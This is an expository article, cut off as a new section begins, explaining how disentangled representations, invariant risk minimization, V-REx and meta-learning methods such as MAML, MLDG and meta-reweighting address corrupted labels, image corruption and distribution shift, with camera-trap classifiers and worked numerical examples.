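# Disentangled, invariant and meta-learning as ways to simplify tasks and withstand corrupted data

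## What data corruption is and why simpler subtasks might help

In machine learning, data corruption is damage to the data that a model learns from or works on. It may affect the inputs (noise, blur, missing parts) or the labels, which are the answers that come with the training examples. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from these examples rather than following hand-written rules, so bad examples make it perform worse. Accuracy also tends to fall when the data in use differ from the training data, even if nothing is damaged. Some proposed remedies break the task into simpler parts. Some of these methods give the model labels for intermediate steps; others separate the properties that vary across the data, keep only the relations that hold everywhere, or train the learning process itself to adapt quickly. With all of these methods, researchers hope that small parts will be easier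 to learn and that damage to one part won't affect the rest.

### An animal classifier in trouble

Biologists survey wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a standard image classifier to distinguish 15 kinds of animal, using photographs from ten such cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new photographs from the same ten places and 41.04% of photographs from nine places not used in training. The new places were in the same region and had roughly the same overall mix of species. They differed mostly in the scenery, the light and the camera.

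An image classifier may learn to rely on the background. If coyotes mostly walk past one camera, the rocks in front of that camera help predict "coyote". Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested this kind of reliance with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes commonly used to test image classifiers. They cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds less and less related to the object. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most to the least related backgrounds. When six of the models were given only a background with the object painted out, they still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Yet placing the object on a plain background lowered accuracy by only 12 to 16 points, so these models rely mainly on the object and use the background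 as a supplement.

Less controlled tests warrant some caution. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that a model may do worse on animals in unusual settings because the species there are easy to confuse, not because of the background. The cut-and-paste results are harder to explain this way, since Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the individual object, its size and its placement.

Fog over one of the old cameras is an example of input corruption. The animal is still there, but the spots that would identify it may no longer be visible in the image, and handling the background better won't recover them.

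With label noise, the photograph is intact but its label is wrong. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had experts check 13,450 wildlife photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, and found 12.3% mislabelled. Of the 50 photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", a rare nocturnal species, at most two showed one, and nearly all the others showed pet ferrets indoors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates an error rate of at least 6% for ImageNet as a whole. The true rate could be higher because people checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the whole validation set and found an error rate of about 12%.

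The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out three models of it:

- In symmetric noise, each label flips with the same fixed probability, to any other class with equal chance.
- In class-conditional noise, the chance of each mistake depends on the true class. A tiger is likelier to end up as a cheetah than as a CD player.
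- In instance-dependent noise, it depends on the particular picture too, so that hard pictures attract more wrong labels.

Random label flips tend to average out over many examples, but a model that perfectly fits the ferret labels has learned to call a pet ferret a black-footed one. Islam and colleagues also show how damaged inputs can lead to wrong labels. As they lowered the contrast in a photograph of a dog, the fur and snout faded, and the panel of classifiers that stood in for human annotators began to classify it as a black cat. Fog in an image can likewise cause labelling errors that end up in the training data.

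The move to a new camera is an example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distributions of the training data and the data a model meets in use. Let $x$ be the photograph and $y$ the species. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs $p(x)$, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night; label shift, a change in how common each class is, $p(y)$, while each class looks the same; and concept shift, a change in which label goes with a given input, $p(y \mid x)$. Real moves combine these shifts. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training with a small added module on African camera-trap photographs, it scored 84.77% on African photographs and 16.17% on American ones. The list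 of species changed along with the scenery, so the drop can't be attributed to background alone.

Fog that appears only after training is also a distribution shift, and *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) treats it as one. Corruption still deserves its own name because fog destroys information, whereas the coyote may be as visible as ever at a new location. Remedies don't reliably carry over either. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) notes that models can withstand image corruptions and still fail when the dataset changes. And a model trained on wrong labels will fail on clear photographs from its own cameras, with no shift in the inputs. "Robustness" is used for all of these cases, so the word means little unless one specifies what the model is robust to. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues,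 2022), a systematic review of several hundred papers, calls the notion ill-defined.

### Why ordinary training picks up the background

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples, it looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong each answer is. Nothing in this sum distinguishes an animal's shape from the rocks behind it. Whatever lowers the average is welcome.

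*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point with cows and camels. If most cows in the training set stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, "green means cow" is a simple and accurate rule, but it fails for a cow on a beach. The paper's solution starts from environments, also called domains, which are groups of data each collected under one set of conditions, such as one camera or one country. Perhaps 80% of cows stand in pasture in the first environment and 90% in the second. This difference suggests that the pasture is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to it changes elsewhere. The shape of a cow is an invariant feature, with the same relation to the label in every environment. ERM pools and shuffles the data, which discards the differences between environments that help tell the two kinds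 of feature apart.

A small example from the same paper has the advantage that one can do the sums. Let $X_1$ be a cause of the quantity $Y$ that the model should predict, and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The environments differ in $\sigma^2$. The best linear prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself in every environment. With both variables available, the best weights are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. These are 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. ERM on the pooled data gives weights between these, so it relies almost entirely on $X_2$. This minimizes the average squared error, which is below 1, compared with 10 or 20 for the rule that uses $X_1$ alone. But if something then fixes $X_2$ at a million, the ERM prediction is off by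 nearly a million, while the $X_1$ rule works as before. Invariance therefore protects the model in unfamiliar conditions but makes it less accurate in familiar ones.

How much to give up for protection depends on the goal. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to minimise the error in the worst environment, $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ in environment $e$, and $e$ ranges over every environment that could arise, including ones absent from training. In domain generalisation, the setting for new cameras, researchers train a model on several environments and test it on others. Koh and colleagues usually measure the average error in the test environments.

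A factor of variation is a property that varies across the data, such as species, lighting, background or density of fog. Beery and colleagues list six that make animals hard to recognise in their camera-trap images: illumination, motion blur, distance, occlusion, camouflage and perspective. These factors describe the data and need not match anything inside a trained model, which may mix species and lighting in every one of its internal numbers.

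### Scoring a model in the fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual way of measuring robustness to damaged images. It applied 15 corruptions, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, measures average performance over common damage, while tests of adversarial robustness measure performance under the worst small change an attacker could make.

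For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of wrong answers at severity $s$. Since some corruptions are harder than others, the score divides by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average score over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7%. It scored 66% on fog, so it made about two thirds as many mistakes in fog as AlexNet did.

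A model can get a better mCE just by being more accurate overall. For example, a classifier that errs on 10% of clean images and 40% of foggy ones has a lower error in fog than one that errs on 30% and 45%, but its error rises by 30 points instead of 15. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative score, which subtracts clean error from both the model's and the baseline's corrupted error before dividing the first by the second. They found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet on this measure.

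The ImageNet-C protocol discourages training on the test corruptions, but Mintun and colleagues showed that this safeguard is weaker than it looks. Overlaying shifted copies of a training image produces something much like motion blur, and models trained on such images did better on motion blur without being trained on it directly. Methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on new corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. The benchmark also reuses ImageNet's labels, including the errors that Volkov and colleagues counted, so some of the errors it records on foggy images come from wrong labels. It dates from 2019 and may no longer be difficult for modern models.

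### Two meanings of "simpler"

A task can be simpler because it needs fewer examples or less computation. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the classical question of how large a sample must be before empirical risk minimization (ERM) comes close to the best predictor in its class.

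The answer depends on how flexible the class is, and for yes-or-no questions the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that one can place so that the class contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them. Take rules of the form "anything heavier than $t$ is a bear". They can label a single animal either way, by moving $t$. Given two animals of different weights, no such rule makes the lighter one a bear and the heavier one not, so the VC dimension is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3. If a class has VC dimension $d$, then on the order of

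$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples suffice for ERM to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A subtask with a tenth of the VC dimension needs roughly a tenth of the data, as long as $d$ is the larger term.

This guarantee assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. It does not cover fog that arrives later or a camera on another continent. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, it guarantees only that the result will be close to the rule that best fits those labels. Zhao notes that bounds of this general type can be valid but numerically loose for large neural networks.

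A learner needs computation as well as examples, and reducing one can increase the other. For example, the right rule might be an "or" of three "and"s: striped and small, or spotted and nocturnal, or horned and large. A modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but finding a rule of exactly that form is NP-hard, so probably no fast general method exists. If the learner can choose from a wider family of rules, each an "and" of many three-way "or"s, a fast method does exist, but it needs more examples. Splitting a task into subtasks may therefore reduce the data needed but increase the computation, or the reverse. It may also require more labels, since someone has to supply the answers to the intermediate steps.

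### The claim, premise by premise

The argument for simpler subtasks is a chain:

1. The problem splits into parts.
2. Each part is easier to learn than the whole.
3. Corruption or shift damages only a few of the parts.
4. The other parts keep working, and the damaged ones are cheap to repair.

The first two premises are appealing because a model that handled each factor separately would have far less to cover. For example, 15 species, 20 backgrounds and five kinds of weather make 1,500 combinations but only 40 separate values. The model benefits only if the factors can be separated, which may not be possible with a white animal in snow.

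The kinds of damage differ most on the third premise. A new background is close to the ideal case, in which only one factor changes. The ferret labels corrupt the task of naming species but not the task of finding the animal. Fog changes nearly every pixel and may well degrade every part at once. The second premise also doesn't support the third, because a part that is easy to learn can still be the first to fail.

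Beery and colleagues' experiment suggests that simplifying a task can reduce errors without reducing the relative effect of a change in location. When they cropped each photograph to the animal, which separates finding the animal from naming it, errors fell by more than half, to 8.14% at old locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but moving to a new location raised the error rate by 140%, compared with 115% for whole photographs. People had also drawn the boxes used for cropping. A working system would have to find the animal itself, and the naming step can't recover an animal that the finding step has missed.

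Different kinds of evidence test different steps of the argument. A proof can settle a premise for every problem that meets its assumptions, but whether photographs of coyotes meet them has to be checked empirically. Controlled experiments, in which the researcher sets each factor by hand, are the best way to find out which premise fails, though the images may be too tidy to resemble those found in practice. Benchmarks provide realistic data and a fair comparison with ERM, but a better score seldom shows which step produced it. Systems in use test the whole argument, including the resources needed for repairs, but they tend to change many things at once, and there is rarely an otherwise identical system that doesn't split the task to compare them with.

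## How the three kinds of method are trained

ERM minimises the average error on the pooled training data. Disentanglement, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and meta-learning each minimise a different quantity, and they usually need extra information to compute it, such as pairs of related images, a record of where each photograph came from, or a few labels that someone has checked.

### Separating the factors

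Most disentanglement methods start from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each number $z_j$ in the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from numbers drawn at random from these distributions.

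Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put a weight $\beta$ on one of the two terms in the VAE's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution for this image, $q(z\mid x)$, is from a fixed reference distribution, $p(z)$, whose coordinates are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. With $\beta = 1$, the model is an ordinary VAE. With $\beta$ below 1, it behaves more like a plain autoencoder (*Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization*, 2025). Disentanglement normally uses $\beta$ above 1.

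For a single coordinate the KL term is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

A coordinate that carries no information about the image has mean 0 and variance 1, so its KL penalty is zero. If a coordinate instead has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 for a given image, its penalty is about 3.8. At $\beta = 4$ that becomes about 15, so the coordinate is worth using only if it improves the log-probability of the image by more than that. Higgins and colleagues hoped that, for images produced by independent factors, the code with the lowest penalty would give each factor its own coordinate.

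Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, showed what a large $\beta$ costs. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term splits exactly in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over all the images. The first part, $I(x;z)$, is the amount of information the code holds about the image. Shrinking the second part pushes the code's coordinates towards independence. Raising $\beta$ penalises both parts more heavily, so the coordinates become more independent but the code holds less information about the image. Higgins and colleagues report that fine detail is lost, which could matter for an animal identifiable only by its spots.

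Kim and Mnih's own method, FactorVAE, leaves the original VAE loss alone and adds a separate penalty,

$$\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

which is zero when the coordinates are independent. One can't compute it directly for a large dataset. FactorVAE therefore trains another network to tell real codes from codes whose coordinates it has shuffled between images, and uses that network's success to estimate the penalty. A low value isn't enough by itself, since a code that ignores the image altogether scores a perfect zero.

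The loss does not determine which $\beta$ to use. Higgins and colleagues used 250 for photographs of celebrities, 20 for rendered faces and 5 for chairs, and they suggest choosing it with known factors or by looking at the output. Choosing $\beta$ is hard partly because the two terms of the loss can differ by orders of magnitude, so *L-VAE* (2025) learns the balance between them during training.

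Independent coordinates may also not match the factors a person would name. For example, two coordinates might each mix species and lighting and still be independent. No unsupervised objective can guarantee a match without further assumptions, so later versions add some information about the factors.

The most direct way is to label them. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, kept the unsupervised loss for all images and added a term for the few that have factor labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) writes out a term of this kind. If $y_j$ is the value of factor $j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\hat y_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the code squashed into the same range, the extra loss is

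$$\gamma \sum_j \big[-y_j \log \hat y_j - (1-y_j)\log(1-\hat y_j)\big].$$

Training with a few factor labels ties coordinate 1 to, say, lighting and coordinate 2 to distance. Locatello and colleagues used as few as 100 labelled images, which for one dataset was 0.01% of the total. They found the approach surprisingly tolerant of errors when each factor label had a 10% chance of being random. Those errors were in the descriptions of the images, which is a different problem from wrong species labels in the final task.

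Pairs of images can replace the labels. Two frames that a camera trap takes a second apart share the background, the light and the species, while the animal has moved. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, train on such pairs without being told what changed. For each pair, the algorithm:

1. encodes both images and measures, for each coordinate, how much the two encodings differ: $\delta_j = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_j\mid x_1)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid x_2))$;
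2. sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference, $\tau = \tfrac12(\max_j \delta_j + \min_j \delta_j)$;
3. treats every coordinate with $\delta_j < \tau$ as shared, and replaces its two encodings with their average;
4. decodes both images from the altered codes and applies the β-VAE loss to each.

With differences of 0.1, 0.3, 4.0 and 0.2, the threshold is 2.05, so only the third coordinate can differ. The model has to encode anything that changed between the frames in that coordinate, or the decoder can't rebuild both images. Unless all the differences are equal, the rule treats at least one coordinate as shared, even for two images with nothing in common, so it relies on pairs in which only some factors change. Most of the separation seems to come from these pairs, because *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that $\beta = 1$, which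 adds no extra pressure towards independence, usually worked best in this setting.

A classifier only needs the factors that identify the species to be separated from the rest, which researchers call nuisance factors, rather than every factor separated from every other. Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance*, describe an earlier method that divides the code into a predictive part $z_p$ and a nuisance part $z_n$, and makes prediction and reconstruction compete for information. Their own method further divides $z_n$ into known nuisances, which vary in a controlled way between paired images, and unknown ones.

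Training combines several checks on the code. Zhu and colleagues tell the model how many factors differ between two images, but not which. The model leaves that many of the most different nuisance coordinates in place and swaps the others between the images. If it has found the right ones, the swap changes nothing, so the loss penalises any change in the rebuilt pictures. For the predictive part, the model averages $z_p$ over images of the same class and rebuilds each picture from the average plus its own $z_n$. A poor result means that $z_p$ was carrying something specific to the picture. The full loss is

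$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{VAE}} + \alpha L_{\text{swap}} + \beta L_{\text{cluster}} + \gamma L_{\text{average}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $L_{\text{cluster}}$ draws the predictive codes of each class together. The three weights all need tuning.

If fog density varies across the training images, the encoder may learn to treat it as another factor, put it in a nuisance coordinate and keep $z_p$ steady. But the encoder still computes $z_p$ from the foggy pixels, and none of these losses constrains its output for fog thicker than any in training or for a new kind of corruption.

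### Keeping what holds in every environment

IRM doesn't try to describe the whole image. Arjovsky and colleagues divide the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. The objective has two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

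The upper level minimizes the total error over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. The constraint requires $w$ to also be the best possible classifier for these features in each environment separately. The best classifier would give the green background of the cow photographs more weight in one environment than in the other. No single $w$ can be best in both, so $\Phi$ has to drop the background.

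Solving this exactly is hard, because checking the constraint for one $\Phi$ means training a classifier in every environment, and $\Phi$ changes at each step. One might instead penalise the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that this fails even in a linear example. As $\Phi$ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight, so the penalty jumps at the point where it should vanish.

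The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient measures whether multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in environment $e$. If it would, 1 is not the best classifier there, and the penalty is positive. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance, and at $\lambda = 0$ the method minimises only the summed error. For squared error the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$, with the average taken within the environment.

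Training uses a gradient estimated from samples, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches. A model that always predicts zero also minimizes the penalty, because its gradient is zero everywhere, and only the error term rules it out. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that with small samples, even a near-zero penalty needn't mean that the model has found an invariant rule. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) lists several successors, including one that limits the information in $\Phi$ and one that recasts the problem as a game between environments.

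*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty. Its main method, V-REx, compares the errors themselves:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta),\dots,R^m(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. A model that uses the background will usually do better where the background is more reliable, and the variance penalises that difference. V-REx may make the model worse in its best environment to even things out.

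The word "extrapolation" comes from a companion method that minimises the error in an imagined, more extreme environment. If the error is 10% at one camera and 20% at another, the method can extend the trend by another 10 percentage points and minimise the resulting 30%. This assumes that conditions in use will differ in the same direction as they did between the training environments, but to a greater degree.

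Both IRMv1 and V-REx need to know which environment each example came from. Camera-trap photographs usually come with a camera number that can identify the environment, but pictures gathered from the web don't. The choice of groups also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution and so give the method no useful information, while dividing the data by some arbitrary variable can create spurious relations or destroy the invariant one.

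Some conditions also change gradually, such as daylight fading over hours, so any boundary between "day" and "dusk" is arbitrary. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) replaces environment labels with the order in which the data was collected. A statistical test on the model's features, taken in that order, gives a number that tends to grow when their distribution changes over time. Training adds this number to the usual loss, so the encoder learns features that no longer show the change. The method needs the original order, which many datasets lose when they are shuffled.

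### One example worked through

The earlier example, in which $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, becomes easy to calculate if one number $s$ controls each environment. Let $s$ be both the variance of $X_1$, whose mean is 0, and the variance of the noise in $Y$. There are two training environments, with $s = 1$ and $s = 4$. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is 1 in both. For $X_2$ it is the covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X_2$,

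$$\frac{2s}{2s+1},$$

which is 2/3 at $s=1$ and 8/9 at $s=4$. The relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ changes with the environment, so IRM keeps $X_1$.

By contrast, when ERM is limited to one feature and trained on equal amounts of data from each environment, it selects $X_2$ with a coefficient of 5/6, which lies between the best coefficients for the two environments. The table compares this rule with the invariant one.

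| | Predict $X_1$ | Predict $\tfrac56 X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at $s=1$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| Squared error at $s=4$ | 4 | 0.92 |
| IRMv1 penalty, both environments, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0 | 1.39 |
| Variance of the two errors | 2.25 | 0.007 |
| Added error from test-time noise of variance $v$ | $v$ | $0.69\,v$ |

The gradients in the IRMv1 penalty for the $X_2$ rule are $+0.83$ at $s=1$ and $-0.83$ at $s=4$. They cancel in the pooled data, so they do not move ERM away from this rule. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they do not cancel. When $\lambda$ exceeds 2.4, the IRMv1 objective is lower for the $X_1$ rule than for this $X_2$ rule, even though the $X_1$ rule has the larger error. If the model can combine both features, the only linear rules with zero penalty in both environments are predicting $X_1$ and always predicting zero, and predicting $X_1$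 has half the total error of always predicting zero.

V-REx instead favors the $X_2$ rule over the $X_1$ rule at every value of $\lambda$, because the $X_2$ rule has nearly equal errors. The $X_1$ rule has errors of 1 and 4 because $Y$ itself is noisier in one environment, which no model using only $X_1$ can correct. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes this weakness and reports that V-REx did poorly on tasks where the noise in $Y$ varied between environments. A foggy camera could cause the same problem, since its pictures are harder for any model.

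If a rule multiplies its feature by $b$, then adding independent noise of variance $v$ to that feature at test time raises the expected squared error by $b^2 v$. The increase is $v$ for the invariant rule, which has $b = 1$, and $25v/36$ for the $X_2$ rule. Choosing the invariant feature gives no protection when that feature is itself corrupted, and here it makes the model somewhat more sensitive to noise than choosing $X_2$.

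The difference grows if ERM can use both features, in which case it learns $\tfrac27 X_1 + \tfrac57 X_2$. Noise on $X_1$ then raises ERM's error by only $4v/49$, about a twelfth of the increase for the invariant rule, because most of ERM's prediction comes from $X_2$. Noise on $X_2$ raises ERM's error but doesn't affect the invariant rule, so which model is safer depends on which feature is corrupted.

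This is consistent with the case for IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to $X_1$ itself, because $Y$ depends on $X_1$ and changes with it. Fog on a lens changes the reading of $X_1$ but not $Y$. If noise of variance $v$ were also present during training, the best coefficient for the noisy reading would be $s/(s+v)$, which depends on $s$. Neither feature would then be invariant, and the only linear rule without a penalty would be to always predict zero.

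### Learning how to adapt

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017. It trains a model to be easy to adjust, whereas IRM trains one rule to work without adjustment. MAML uses many tasks, for example one for each camera, and splits each task's data in two. The model adapts using one part and is tested on the other.

Let $\theta$ be the model's shared starting parameters. In the inner loop, the algorithm takes a gradient step for each task $i$ on the adaptation data:

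$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{adapt}}(\theta).$$

In the outer loop, it measures how well each adapted model does on the checking data, and changes the starting point to improve that:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{check}}(\theta_i').$$

The outer gradient includes second derivatives because $\theta_i'$ depends on $\theta$ through the inner gradient step. These derivatives take a lot of computation for a large network, and a common approximation leaves them out. The inner loop may also take several steps.

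MAML and ERM can choose different values even for a model with one parameter, such as a brightness correction $\theta$. Suppose the day camera's loss is $\theta^2/2$, lowest at $\theta = 0$, and the night camera's loss is $(\theta-10)^2/4$, lowest at $\theta = 10$. ERM minimises the sum of the two losses and gives $\theta = 3.33$. MAML with one inner step of size $\alpha = 1$ minimises the sum after that step, so it starts at $\theta = 10$, even though the sum before adaptation is higher there than at 3.33. The day camera's gradient at 10 is 10, so one step takes it to 0. The night camera is already at its best value, so both losses end at zero. From 3.33, one step also takes the day camera to 0 but takes the night camera only to 6.67.

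MAML separates what all tasks share from what each task has to learn for itself. For a new task, it needs a few labelled examples for the inner step. If those labels are wrong, the step goes in the wrong direction, and the basic algorithm has no way to check them.

Domain generalisation usually doesn't allow even those few examples. Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), by Da Li and colleagues, uses the same two-step idea to train a model that will face new environments unadapted. At each iteration it holds out some of the training environments. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average loss on the environments that remain and $G(\theta)$ the loss on the held-out ones. MLDG minimises

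$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)\big).$$

The second term is the loss in the held-out environments after a tentative step that used only the others. For a small step,

$$G\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big) \approx G(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta),$$

so the objective favours parameters at which an improvement in some environments is also an improvement in the rest. Learning the rocks at one camera tends to fail this test at another. The choice of held-out environments changes from one iteration to the next, and so MLDG, like IRM, needs environment labels.

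MLDG's test is weaker than IRM's in one respect, because a held-out environment reveals a spurious feature only if relying on that feature raises the error there. In the worked example, a rule based mostly on $X_2$ has a lower error than one based on $X_1$ in both training environments, so MLDG with a small tentative step would keep $X_2$.

### Learning which examples to trust

None of these objectives, as it stands, checks whether a training label is correct. Meta-reweighting does, by giving each training example a weight and learning the weights from a clean subset, a small set of examples with trusted labels. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure shared by several such methods. It uses $n$ training examples with losses $l_i$ and weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and $m$ clean examples with losses $l_j^{\text{clean}}$. Each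 round has four steps.

1. Take a tentative training step with the current weights, without keeping the result:
$$\hat\theta(w) = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, l_i(\theta).$$

2. Measure the loss of this tentative model on the clean subset:
$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} l_j^{\text{clean}}\big(\hat\theta(w)\big).$$

3. Move each weight in the direction that would have reduced the clean loss, then clip it to the allowed range:
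$$w_i \leftarrow \min\Big\{1,\ \max\Big\{0,\ w_i - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}}{\partial w_i}\Big\}\Big\}.$$

4. Go back to the original $\theta$ and take the real training step with the new weights.

By the chain rule, the derivative in the third step is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\; \nabla l_i(\theta)\cdot \nabla \bar l^{\,\text{clean}}(\hat\theta),$$

where $\bar l^{\,\text{clean}}$ is the average clean loss. An example gains weight if learning from it moves the model in a direction that also helps on the clean subset, and loses weight if it moves the model the other way. A pet ferret with the label "black-footed ferret" should lose weight, provided the clean subset contains enough correctly labelled ferrets to oppose it.

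Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, starting at 0, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$. One training example has the correct label $+1$, another has the wrong label $-1$, and the one clean example has the label $+1$. Both training examples start with weight ½, so their gradients cancel and the tentative step leaves $\theta$ at 0, as ordinary training would. The clean example's loss falls as $\theta$ rises, so the weight update favours the correctly labelled training example. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3 after one round and about 0.88 and 0.11 after two. The third update would take them above 1 and below 0, so they are clipped to 1 and 0, and the model then learns only from the correctly labelled example.

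The signal from the clean loss fades as the model fits the clean subset, so the weights can become unreliable late in training. The method is also hard to scale to large networks because, as Zhang and colleagues note, differentiating through a training step takes a lot of memory and computation.

Meta-reweighting assigns weights to whole training examples and does not separate the features within them. If every correctly labelled coyote in the clean subset stands in front of the same rocks, the method can favour training examples that teach the model to associate those rocks with coyotes. A blurred photograph with the correct label may keep its full weight or lose it, depending on whether its gradient agrees with those of the clean photographs. In either case, the algorithm does not remove the blur, and it does not correct blurred photographs the model receives once it is in use.

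## Proofs about splitting a task into subtasks

Disentanglement, IRM and meta-learning rely on training to find the simpler parts of a task, but an engineer can also split the task by hand. In end-to-end training, one model learns to map the raw input to the final answer, using labels only for the answer. Subtask supervision adds labels for the intermediate steps. A module is a part of the model dedicated to one step. Theorists have proved that such splits can save enormous amounts of data or computation, but the proofs depend on assumptions that corrupted data can violate.

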